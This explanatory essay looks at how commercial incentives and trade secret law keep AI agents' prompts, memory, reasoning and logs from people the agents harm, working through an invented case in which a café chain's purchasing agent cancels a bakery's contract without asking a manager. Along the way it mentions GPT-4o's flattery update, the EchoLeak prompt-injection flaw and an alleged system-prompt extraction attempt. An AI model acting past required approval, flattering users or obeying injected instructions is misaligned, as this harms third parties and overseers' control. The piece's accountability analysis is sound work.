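# How commercial incentives keep AI agents' inner workings hidden from the people harmed

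## The records an AI agent leaves and who holds them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. Ordinary software turns some of that text into actions. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and buy supplies, so an agent's mistakes can affect people who never used it and may not know it exists.

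To find out why an agent did harm, someone has to examine records of its inputs and outputs. Most of those records sit with the developer, which trains the model the agent runs on, and the deployer, which puts the agent to use. One company may be both. The harmed person (here including organisations, and third parties as well as users) usually knows little more than the outcome. Developers and deployers have commercial reasons to keep the records to themselves, including protecting trade secrets, keeping information from competitors and avoiding lawsuits. They also have reasons that most people would accept, such as protecting other customers' privacy. Commercial incentives explain only part of what the harmed person can't find out, because researchers can't yet fully explain how a large model gets from its input to its output.

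### One cancelled contract

In an invented case, a chain of forty cafés buys its bread from a bakery with nine employees. The chain pays the bakery late twice in the spring, and the bakery complains. The chain's AI purchasing agent handles the complaints and saves the note "Bakery reported late payments, March and April." Some weeks later, a routine that condenses old notes shortens it to "Bakery late, March and April." In June, a manager asks the agent to end contracts with unreliable suppliers. The agent reads the note, cancels the bakery's contract and sends an email citing repeated lateness. The bakery has never made a late delivery. When it asks why the contract was cancelled, the chain replies that the decision followed a review of supplier performance.

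*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), a study of how to repair agents with bad memories, calls the fault in the note summary-drift. In its example, a customer has returned defective headphones and wants a refund, but after a bad summary the agent's memory records that the customer is keeping the headphones and waiting for a replacement. The study also covers notes that are out of date or belong to a different user. Any of these faults could have produced the email the bakery received, and the bakery cannot tell which one did.

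The run itself goes roughly like this.

1. The model receives its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user speaks to it. The café chain wrote most of it: the agent's role, its spending limits, when to ask a person.
2. The manager's request arrives. It contains the word "unreliable" and no definition of it.
3. The agent consults its memory, meaning information kept from earlier sessions and fed back to the model later. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of documentation for companies that build on its models, walks through a similar case: an agent with a customer's complaint to answer first lists the files in its memory directory, then opens the one with the service guidelines, then drafts a reply.
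4. The model writes a chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer or action. In the bakery's case this might run: late twice, policy allows termination after two late deliveries, another bakery is available.
5. The model issues tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, here one to the contract-management software to end a particular contract and another to the email service.
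6. The results come back as text, and the agent tells the manager that it has removed three suppliers.

All six steps run on scaffolding, the ordinary software that assembles the model's inputs and carries out its tool calls. If the café chain had a rule that a manager must approve every termination, that rule was probably in the scaffolding, and a bug there could have skipped it.

The agent's decision trace is everything it read, wrote, called and received, in order, on the way to the cancellation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on agents that work across organisations, recommends logging each agent's actions, the messages passed between agents, intermediate outputs and the relevant context. It also recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, since two copies of the same model are otherwise hard to tell apart in a log. That would matter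 to the bakery if one agent condensed the notes and another cancelled the contract.

### Who holds each part

The café chain holds its own part of the system prompt, the manager's request and the tool calls. Under the arrangement Anthropic documents, it also holds the memory, because the model only asks for a file and the deployer's application fetches it from storage the deployer controls. But when a deployer switches the memory tool on, Anthropic's system automatically adds an instruction to the system prompt for the model to view its memory directory before doing anything else. If the deployer also uses the feature that summarises long conversations, Anthropic's servers do the summarising.

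The history of a note is easier to trace for agents that Anthropic hosts. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows which agent and session a memory came from. The café chain could probably use it to find in a few minutes when "reported late payments" became "late". The deployer can also roll a note back to an earlier version or redact content from its history, which helps protect privacy but can make the note harder to use as evidence later.

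The deployer usually doesn't have the chain of thought, however. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a deployer can receive a summary written by a separate model or, by default on Anthropic's recent models, an empty field. Either comes with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the deployer passes back unread so that the model can continue where it left off. No setting returns the raw text, though the deployer pays for all of it. OpenAI's documentation describes much the same arrangement, in which reasoning items are opaque and a deployer that stores nothing on OpenAI's servers gets them in encrypted form. So even if the café chain cooperated fully, the bakery still couldn't see the full reasoning, because only the developer can read it.

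The company behind the contract software holds its own log of what each request was, when it arrived and whose credentials it used. A fourth company may also be involved, because many businesses build their agents on a platform that sits between them and the developer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. In one of its case studies, HubSpot's Breeze, a business fills in template prompts and the platform automatically picks an OpenAI model. The Index describes such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business, neither of which fully sees what the other contributed.

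Staufer and colleagues also looked at what agents show the people who operate them. Ten of the 30 gave detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and another six gave summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. The researchers relied on public documentation up to the end of 2025, so some agents may show more. These displays are for customers, though, and the bakery isn't one. For 21 of the 30 agents, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI, so the bakery may not even know that it has been dealing with software.

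*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep the records coherent across organisations. The logs are meant to let "authorised parties" reconstruct what happened, but a supplier that has just lost its contract would not obviously count as one.

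Keeping good records doesn't seem to slow an agent much. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a checkpoint that examines each action before it runs and writes a tamper-evident record, and they measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Logging also requires storage and raises privacy concerns, but a company that says it would slow its agent down has a weak case.

### What an investigator would need

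*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the most usable framework for connecting causes to records. It borrows from accident investigation, especially in aviation, where investigators trace a crash back through a chain of causes, from an organisation's habits down to one person's slip. The paper proposes three groups of causes for incidents involving agents.

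System causes come from how companies built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and human feedback, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding. One of the paper's examples is from May 2025, when a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Contextual causes are specific to one use, such as a vague task, a tool that is broken or has too many permissions, or information that is missing, false or planted by an attacker. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent handles its inputs, which the paper sorts into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. The paper uses these terms to describe behaviour, without implying that the agent has a human-like mind.

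The bakery's case includes factors from each group. The routine that condensed the notes is part of the system. The false note and the undefined term "unreliable" are context. Taking "late" to mean late deliveries is an error of understanding, and cancelling without asking anyone may be an error of decision. Which factor matters most depends partly on who wants to know. The developer can change the model, the café chain can require approval for cancellations, and a court would want to know who should have done what.

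To tell the causes apart, Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds of information. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and each piece of scaffolding. System documentation and access include the exact model version, the training methods, a log of recent changes and, in serious cases, supervised access to the system so that investigators can rerun the incident. Tool information covers what each tool could do, what state it was in and what errors it returned. Some of these records help identify only one kind of cause. The user's prompt, for example, helps identify causes in the context, and scaffolding logs help identify causes in the system. The model's reasoning and actions help identify all three kinds, so a missing raw chain of thought is an especially serious gap. Even the raw chain of thought is imperfect evidence, because the written reasoning doesn't always match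 the process that produced the action.

Their worked example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could tell from public advisories that the scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the logs, the reasoning traces and the documentation of Microsoft's defences. Public databases of AI incidents also lack these records because they draw on news reports and voluntary submissions.

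*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that act on bad stored records, offers a more exact test for a case like the bakery's. It calls a record "decision-critical" if changing or removing that record alone, with the task and the other retrieved records unchanged, would change the action the model proposes. For the bakery, an investigator would restore "reported late payments" in place of "late", leave everything else alone and run the agent again. If the contract now survives, the note was decision-critical. A model can give different answers to the same input, so the investigator would want to run each version several times.

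Peng and colleagues tried this kind of swap on 150 coding tasks. With the right record in memory, the agent reached a correct and safe outcome 80.7% of the time. When only that record was wrong, the rate fell to 38.7%, and unsafe actions rose from none to 42.7% of cases. Deleting the bad record helped only a little (45.3% correct), since the agent then lacked information it needed. No attacker was involved. The tasks were chosen to depend on what was in memory, so the percentages don't carry over to purchasing, but they make it quite believable that a bakery could lose its contract because of one shortened note.

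The agent could also have misread an accurate note. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for how agents use what they remember, reports that across three memory systems 61–62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the right memory. Even if the routine had never changed the bakery's note, the agent might have read "reported late payments" and still concluded that the bakery was unreliable. The remedy would then be different, and perhaps the responsible company too. To find out, someone needs the note as it stood on the day, the other records that the agent retrieved, the system prompt and the same version of the model. The café chain has most of these, but the developer controls the model.

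| Record | What it would settle for the bakery | Who holds it | Usual reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Whether the chain told the agent to drop suppliers after two late deliveries | Deployer; the developer may add text | Trade secrecy; usefulness to attackers |
| Manager's request | What the manager asked for | Deployer; developer while it keeps inputs | Business confidentiality; fear of liability |
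| Stored note and earlier versions | Where "late" came from | Deployer, or developer if it hosts the memory | Privacy of others in the same files; fear of liability |
| Raw chain of thought | Whether the model took "late" to mean late deliveries | Developer | Competition; risk of misuse |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent cancelled, when, and with what permissions | Deployer and tool provider | Business confidentiality; security |
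| Scaffolding code and logs | Whether the software should have waited for approval | Deployer or agent platform | Trade secrecy; security |
| Model version, training records, change logs | Whether a recent update changed how the agent behaves | Developer | Trade secrecy; competition |

### Three kinds of opacity and one test

*How the Machine "Thinks"*, a 2016 article by the researcher Jenna Burrell, gives the best-known account of why people can't see into automated decisions. It distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is the reader's lack of expertise. Most people can't read code, so publishing it doesn't help them much. The third comes from the complexity of machine learning itself, where a program may combine so many small numerical weights that even its makers can't follow its working in human terms. Burrell's examples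 were spam filters and handwriting recognition, but the distinction also applies well to today's AI agents.

The bakery faces all three. The café chain won't show it the note. If the chain handed over a thousand pages of logs, the nine bakers would need to hire someone to read them. Even with every log, that expert might be unable to explain why the model treated two words in a file as grounds for ending a contract instead of asking the manager.

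A company can easily conflate commercial and technical opacity. "The model is a black box" may be true and still be a poor answer to someone who asked to see a two-line note. The test is whether a competent reader could answer the question if the company handed over everything it holds. If so, the opacity is commercial; if not, it is technical. The reader has to be competent so that the bakery's lack of an expert doesn't count as a limit of science. And since the records are scattered, "the company" has to mean all the companies involved. Otherwise the café chain could truthfully say that it has given the bakery everything while the developer still holds the chain of thought.

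Most of what the bakery wants to know falls on the commercial side. Someone could look up the note's wording, its earlier version, the manager's request and the approval rule. Finding out whether the note was decisive takes some work, but an investigator with access could rerun the agent and get a good answer. It is harder to find out why the model reads notes so carelessly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had all the records and could only suggest that several changes that each looked good separately may have combined badly.

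"Commercial" in this sense describes what would cure the ignorance and doesn't prove a commercial motive. Companies may also withhold records for privacy or security, which are not in themselves commercial reasons. The files that the agent read in June contain other suppliers' prices and emails, and perhaps a remark about somebody's illness, and those people have done nothing to lose their confidentiality. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs in ordinary incident reports and fuller ones for investigators on request. Security is a concern because a detailed account of how a filter missed a hostile email would also show the next attacker how to get past it. Both reasons are sound, but a company with something to hide can also use them as excuses. One test is whether the company would show the record to a neutral expert bound to silence, which should mostly resolve an objection based only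 on privacy or security but not one based on embarrassment.

The test works badly for records that no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues reported that in May 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. If the bakery spends six weeks writing letters, the developer's copy of the run may be gone before anyone asks for it. Full access would then leave the question open, but not because of any limit of science. It seems fairer to apply the test to the records the companies held on the day of the harm or could cheaply have kept. Some of the lost information may also be recoverable. In controlled experiments, Nian and colleagues recovered part of the information needed to assign responsibility when the conventional logs were missing.

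## When silence pays: the economics of disclosure after harm

A company that holds the records of an incident can often choose whether to show them. Economists have a well-known argument that it should show them even if no law forces it to, because people will take silence as a sign of something bad. This argument mostly fails after an AI agent has done harm, though it works well for apples and diamonds. Its failure helps explain why the bakery got one vague sentence about supplier performance.

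### Why silence should look bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that fits what the seller has told them, so the seller does best by telling the whole truth.

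Economists call this process unravelling when there are several sellers. Suppose five companies sell purchasing agents that wrongly cancel 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 of every 10,000 contracts. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it for free. A buyer would pay $100 a month for a perfect agent and $1 less for each wrongful cancellation per 10,000 contracts. If all five companies keep quiet, the buyer assumes the average of 20 and pays each of them $80. The companies with 0 and 10 therefore publish their figures to get $100 and $90. The three silent companies now average 30 and get $70, so the company with 20 publishes to get $80. The last two average 35 and get $65, so the company with 30 publishes to get $70. Buyers can then work out the worst company's figure even if it stays silent.

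Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one but can't falsify any. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman reports everything. Milgrom noted that this result depends on the buyer being able to check both the salesman's facts and the statement "I have reported everything I know." He thought that games of this kind could also describe regulatory decisions and courtroom battles, but applying them to incidents would depend on the same condition.

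### Why it often doesn't

Proof is rarely free. In a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, a manager who discloses pays a fixed cost, so only good enough news is worth disclosing. As Richardson (2001) summarizes the result in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the higher the cost, the better the news has to be. If publishing costs each of the five companies the equivalent of $12 a month, because competitors learn something from the proof, the companies with 0 and 10 still publish, one after the other. The company with 20 doesn't, because it would end up with $68 and can get $70 by keeping quiet. At a cost of $22, nobody publishes. Buyers can no longer take silence as a sign of a bad record, because companies with middling records are silent too.

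The cost of disclosure may also fall with time. Zhu, in slides on Verrecchia's paper, suggests this could help explain why some companies report their accounts late. A system prompt that competitors would value now may be worth nothing to them a year later. A harmed person therefore has some hope of eventually getting an answer, provided the company hasn't deleted the records by then.

Companies also withhold information that competitors couldn't use. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. His explanation, which Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, is that outsiders don't know whether a manager has anything to disclose, so one who is hiding bad news can look like one who has no news.

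This is a serious problem for the bakery, since a company may have lost or deleted its logs for ordinary reasons. Suppose the agent is at fault in half of 100 cases like the bakery's, and companies keep a usable decision trace 40% of the time. A company will show a trace that clears it, which happens in 20 cases. The company stays silent in the other 80, and the agent was at fault in 50 of those. So silence raises the chance of fault from 50% to only 62.5%. If companies kept traces 90% of the time, silence would raise it to about 91%, and if they always did, to 100%. A rule that made companies keep traces would therefore help the bakery a little, even if the bakery had no right to see them.

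Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that a manager deciding whether to release one fact must also consider what else may turn up. A company that announces on Monday that its agent followed the rules may find a log on Thursday showing that the agent broke them. Waiting can therefore be sensible for an honest company, though to outsiders it looks the same as stalling.

A company that discloses can still choose what people see. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman reports the most favourable pieces. A company that summarises a thousand pages of incident logs in five is in much the same position. Even sceptical readers can't tell what the summary leaves out.

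Some people don't know there is anything to be sceptical about. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a single seller whose product may have a harmful effect that only some customers are aware of. The seller is less likely to disclose when more customers are unaware. If the bakery has never heard of an agent, it can't draw conclusions from a company's silence about that agent.

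Grossman proposed a second solution for cases where quality is too hard to describe or prove. The seller can offer a warranty against something anyone can observe, such as a car breaking down, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. A developer could promise to pay for wrongful cancellations without revealing any of its model's reasoning. But Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, whereas an agent's mistakes also depend on the deployer's prompt, memory and permissions. A warranty also normally protects the customer, here the café chain. Even if it covered the bakery, the bakery could be paid without learning what happened.

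### A company's choice in numbers

After an incident the company is also dealing with a different audience. The buyers in these models decide what to pay for a product, but the bakery may decide to sue. A simple inequality puts the main considerations together. The company discloses if

T + qS > (pD − pW)D + K

The left side shows the gains from disclosing. T is the value of the trust the company earns. S is the penalty for withholding and q is the chance of having to pay it, so disclosure avoids an expected penalty of qS. The right side shows the costs. D is the damages at stake, pD is the chance of losing a lawsuit if the company discloses, and pW is the chance of losing if it withholds. K is the competitive cost of revealing how the system works.

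In an invented example, with money in millions of dollars, T = 0.5, q = 0.1, S = 5, pD = 0.6, pW = 0.2, D = 10 and K = 0.8. The gain from disclosing is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The cost is 0.4 × 10 + 0.8 = 4.8, nearly five times the gain, so the company withholds.

| Change to the example | Gain from disclosing | Cost of disclosing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.8 | Withhold |
| Competitive cost K falls to 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 | Withhold |
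| Chance of a penalty q rises to 0.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 | Disclose |
| Chance of losing while withholding, pW, rises to 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Disclose |
| Records clear the company, so pD falls to 0.05 | 1.0 | −0.7 | Disclose |

Protecting the company's secrets, for instance by limiting who may read the records, reduces K. In this example that changes nothing, because the expected loss in court is still 4.0 even if K falls to zero. So if a company turns down a credible offer to protect its secrets, competition is probably not its main worry.

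Raising pW works much better. Courts can sometimes do this by letting a jury presume that withheld evidence was unfavourable, which makes the jury about as suspicious as Milgrom's buyer. The company then discloses once pW exceeds 0.58 if K is 0.8, or 0.51 if K is 0.1. Protecting secrets therefore helps, but mostly after something else has made silence risky.

The size of the harm also matters. If damages were below $2 million and the other figures stayed the same, the competitive cost would exceed the expected loss in court. The bakery's losses are probably far below that, so the café chain or its suppliers may worry more about competitors than about a lawsuit from the bakery. They would also gain very little trust by satisfying one small bakery, and they may reasonably expect that it will never sue.

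The inequality is a simplification. It treats disclosure as all or nothing and assumes that the company knows what its records show. It counts only one harmed person, though disclosure might bring forward fifty more with the same complaint. It leaves out settlements, legal fees, insurance, the privacy of other people in the files, and managers who think they owe the bakery an answer. It also includes only one company, whereas a café chain might willingly publish a trace that implicated the developer, since that could lower the chain's own chance of losing. The figures show how the parts fit together and are not estimates of what real companies face.

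### Doubting the reasons companies give

A company that withholds records because it fears a lawsuit is unlikely to say so. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that courts and regulators should therefore not take claims of secrecy at face value. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent, here meaning a person or company rather than software, acts on behalf of another party, knows more than that party does, and has different interests. One example is a mechanic who both diagnoses your car and charges for the repair.

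Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal. Companies that use automated systems to make decisions about jobs, housing, education or credit act partly on the public's behalf, because the law already forbids them to discriminate, among other things. Disclosure exposes such a company to liability, reputational damage, lost discretion and competition, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Cofone and Strandburg therefore expect companies to overstate the dangers of disclosure, though they don't think this makes the companies bad actors.

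One danger companies cite is gaming, in which people who know how a system decides manipulate it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that serious gaming requires a loose criterion and something people can easily change without becoming more deserving. If the bakery learned that the agent misreads "late" and began writing "invoice overdue" in its complaints, it would be correcting the agent's error, which Cofone and Strandburg count as a benefit of disclosure.

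Trade secrecy is the other common reason. They see its main purpose as letting innovators recover their investment, so the case for it is strongest when a system works well and competitors would want to copy it. They think it "almost perverse" to protect a bad system to encourage people to build more like it. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that most companies simply assert trade secrecy, even over information that may not qualify, and that outsiders can't check these claims without some disclosure.

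Cofone and Strandburg would start by disclosing a system's error profile, which shows how often it makes each kind of mistake, and for which groups of people, without giving away secrets. A purchasing agent can drop a good supplier or keep a bad one. The café chain will soon notice if a bad supplier doesn't deliver the bread, but it may never find out that it dropped a good one, so it has much more reason to stop the agent from keeping bad suppliers than from dropping good ones. Cofone and Strandburg describe a similar imbalance in PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, and cite false-positive rates of 99.4% to 99.9%. Police departments complain when it misses a crime but not when it raises a false alarm.

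Cofone and Strandburg would have a company justify its system's pattern of errors if the errors are frequent, lopsided or mostly at the expense of one group. Lopsided errors and large differences between groups would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure, so the company would have to disclose more unless it could give a good reason for the pattern. A company with no error profile for an important system would also come under suspicion, and regulators might ban it from using the system. This is a good answer to the problem Dye identified, because having nothing to show would no longer protect a company.

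### One incident has no error rate

The proposal is harder to apply to AI agents. Cofone and Strandburg designed error profiles mainly for systems that make the same yes-or-no decision many times, such as approving loans. They say agents need equivalent measures, such as a consistent lean in one direction or an accuracy rate from an audit. But the bakery has only one cancelled contract. The agent removed three suppliers that day. If one removal was a mistake, the error rate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%, which is too wide to base a presumption on.

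The developer or the agent platform could pool cases from many deployers. If an auditor checked 200 cancellations and found 30 that were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 10% and 21%. That estimate is useful, but it might be a poor guide to this café chain, whose agent has its own prompt, memory and permissions. Someone would also have to ask the suppliers which cancellations were wrong. Some harms are so rare and so large that it would be absurd to wait for enough cases to estimate a rate.

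Rerunning the incident 100 times and counting how often the agent cancels the bakery's contract is more promising, because it would give an error rate for that specific situation. But to produce this evidence, the bakery would need the same records it is trying to obtain.

For agents, it would make more sense to let harm trigger a first round of disclosure. This is compatible with Cofone and Strandburg's approach. They describe phased disclosure, in which a company releases more detail if the first release looks bad, and they don't think the person asking should always have to make a preliminary case. Their point about missing error profiles also extends to decision traces. If a company lets an agent end contracts and can't produce any record of why the agent ended one, that should count against the company.

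It is less clear whether their argument covers the bakery. The claim that a company acts for the public is fairly convincing when it screens job applicants, but weaker when a café chain chooses who supplies its bread, since the law generally leaves that choice to the business. The bakery could still point out that the chain knows more and bears little of the cost of its mistake, but it would be relying more on its contract than on a duty to the public.

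Cofone and Strandburg also want disclosure to vary with the audience. The public would get error profiles and a description of the system's purpose. Independent auditors or an expert agency could examine code and data that would be useful to competitors. In a lawsuit, the other side's lawyers and experts could see more under a protective order, which lets them read confidential material but not share it, or a judge could read the material alone. The bakery, for example, might get the wording of the note directly, while an expert examines the scaffolding code. Cofone and Strandburg admit that these intermediaries have their own conflicts of interest. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee may not examine its system closely.

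A smaller audience mainly reduces K in the inequality. It does little to reduce liability if the audience is a court, because the evidence is just as damaging when only the lawyers and the judge can read it. A company would probably be more open with an auditor who had to keep the findings confidential. But the bakery would then learn little, and it couldn't use the findings to get its money back.

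### Companies that would rather not know

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) shows why requiring companies to disclose everything they know about their products' risks can backfire. In its model, companies choose whether to find out about a risk. For any given amount of knowledge, mandatory disclosure is better, because consumers can use the information. But companies find out more when disclosure is voluntary, since they can keep quiet about bad results. The extra knowledge can be valuable enough to make voluntary disclosure better for society overall.

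Suppose a developer can spend $1 million testing how its agent handles shortened notes. Good and bad results are equally likely. Publishing a good result would add $3 million in sales, while a bad one would cost $3 million in sales if it came out. Assume for simplicity that buyers don't penalise silence, because they can't tell which developers have run the test. If disclosure is voluntary, the developer publishes only a good result, so the test adds $1.5 million in sales on average and is worth running. If disclosure is mandatory, the gains and losses cancel out on average, so the developer doesn't run the test. Then nobody learns whether the agent misreads shortened notes, including the people who could have fixed the problem.

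The same thing could happen with incident records. A company that must hand over decision traces has a reason to record less, and one that must publish internal reviews has a reason not to conduct them. By the time the bakery asks for the June trace, it is too late for a disclosure rule to discourage the company from recording it. But the company will consider the experience when it decides what its next agent should log.

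The solution is probably to require companies to find out how their systems fail, as well as to disclose it. Cofone and Strandburg would do this by making an error profile a condition of using a system. They would also have companies follow best practice in estimating error rates and publish their method, which makes it harder to meet the duty with a test designed to find nothing. A company could still get away with such a test, because it knows much better than the regulator where its agent is likely to fail.

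The result also depends on the liability rule. Polinsky and Shavell find that it holds under negligence, where a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, where the company pays for the harm however careful it was, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. They explain that information about the risk no longer matters to consumers, presumably because they can count on compensation.

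Strict liability would also change a company's choice after an incident. If the bakery didn't have to prove that anyone had been careless, a trace that revealed carelessness would do less damage in court, and pD and pW would move closer together. When they are equal, the company in the example discloses, by 1.0 to 0.8. But the bakery would still have to show that the agent caused its loss, so a company could still have good reason to withhold a trace that proved it.

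## Trade secrecy claims over prompts, memory and traces

A company that doesn't want to show a record can call it a trade secret. Most of what the bakery wants to see doesn't fit the legal definition well, but the bakery might have to go to court before anyone checks the company's claim.

### The legal test

The main federal trade secret law in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue people who steal or misuse their secrets. Under the definition it relies on, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. Improper means include theft, bribery and breaking a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering (taking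 a product apart to see how it works).

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must be secret, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A combination of commonplace parts can count as secret if people in the field don't know the combination.

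The two laws differ on what counts as value. Under the American definition, value comes from what others could gain by using or disclosing the information, which fits a recipe better than an embarrassing log. A court seems unlikely to accept that the log qualifies because the bakery could use it to win damages, since that reasoning would make the evidence of every expensive mistake a trade secret. The European Union directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, are looser. They treat likely harm to a company's "business or financial interests" as a sign of commercial value, and a lawsuit harms those interests. But they also require a legitimate interest in confidentiality, exclude trivial information, and deny protection where disclosure serves the public interest by revealing directly relevant wrongdoing.

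Both laws are mainly about people who take secrets. The café chain can ignore a letter from the bakery without relying on either, since it may owe the bakery no explanation. Trade secrecy matters more when a court, a regulator or a statute demands the information, and even then it doesn't always prevent disclosure. The European directive leaves in force other laws that require disclosure, including disclosure of trade secrets. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that a US court refused xAI a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped California from enforcing a law that makes developers publish documentation about their training data.

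### Six kinds of record

Scaffolding has the strongest claim to trade secrecy because it is source code that outsiders never see and a competitor could use. But the bakery only wants to know whether the software was supposed to wait for a manager's approval, and whether it did. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* quotes a US trial judge who compared a company that described what its software did, without disclosing its methods, to someone alleging the theft of an apple pie recipe without ever identifying the recipe. By the same reasoning, the café chain could probably tell the bakery what its software did without giving away a secret.

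Memory design covers what an agent saves, when it shortens its notes and how it finds them again. Developers can't claim the parts they have published as trade secrets, and Anthropic's documentation explains a good deal about its memory tool. The instructions for condensing notes might still qualify, though a competitor wouldn't want instructions that introduced errors, such as the ones that changed late payments to late bread.

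A raw chain of thought is a harder case. Developers guard it closely, so they easily meet the condition of taking reasonable measures to keep it secret. The value of this material depends mostly on quantity. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains how a competitor can send a model large numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Thousands of raw chains of thought would be valuable for this, but a few hundred words about a bread supplier would not.

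A US appeals court made a similar distinction in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a dispute over a database of life-insurance quotes. A single quote wasn't secret because anyone could get one from a public website, but the court thought that copying a great many might amount to taking a protected part of the database. The comparison is imperfect because the public can't get even one raw chain of thought.

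Memory entries about one person or business are much harder to defend as trade secrets. A complete file on the café chain's suppliers, with prices, would interest another chain, and the European recitals mention information about customers and suppliers as possible trade secrets. But the bakery is asking only for one line about itself. It already knows when the chain paid its invoices, and the chain's note is of no obvious use to a competitor. If the entry were about an individual in the EU, data-protection law would add a separate right to information. That right can apply even where a company invokes trade secrecy, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*.

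The log of one run also has a weak claim to trade secrecy. It would show that the agent opened a file, ended three contracts and sent some emails. The chain can black out the names and prices of the other two suppliers. A company could fairly object to publishing thousands of logs, because together they would reveal how its agent works, but that objection doesn't apply to a single log.

A system prompt can contain both trade secrets and ordinary instructions. *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Ropes & Gray, observes that using AI can create new kinds of information that are commercially valuable if secret. A carefully tested formula for weighing a supplier's price against its reliability could qualify, but an instruction to be polite could not. If the prompt contains a line about dropping suppliers after two late deliveries, the chain could show the bakery that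 line and keep the rest secret.

The developer's trade secrecy claims are weakest for the note and the log, which the bakery needs most, and strongest for the scaffolding and memory design, which it could mostly manage without. The raw chain of thought is an exception, because it is important evidence and the developer has a respectable argument for keeping it secret.

### OpenEvidence and the secret prompt

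It is also unclear whether a system prompt is still secret if the chatbot will recite it to anyone who asks cleverly enough. A series of American lawsuits did not settle the question, though they had looked likely to.

OpenEvidence makes a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's chief medical officer had registered with an invalid professional identification number and tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* quotes the complaint as calling the system prompt "the constitutional framework of any LLM" (large language model).

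Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had never identified its trade secret, since it hadn't shown the prompt even to the court under seal. Some companies, including Anthropic, publish their system prompts, so Pathway said OpenEvidence needed to explain what was special about its own. Pathway also pointed out that the complaint described only attempts to extract the prompt. They took place in a single 15-minute chat, and by Pathway's account the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope.

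The judge never ruled on these arguments. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025, after Doximity, another competitor, bought Pathway. It kept the right to bring the claims again and said it would pursue them in a suit it had already filed against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

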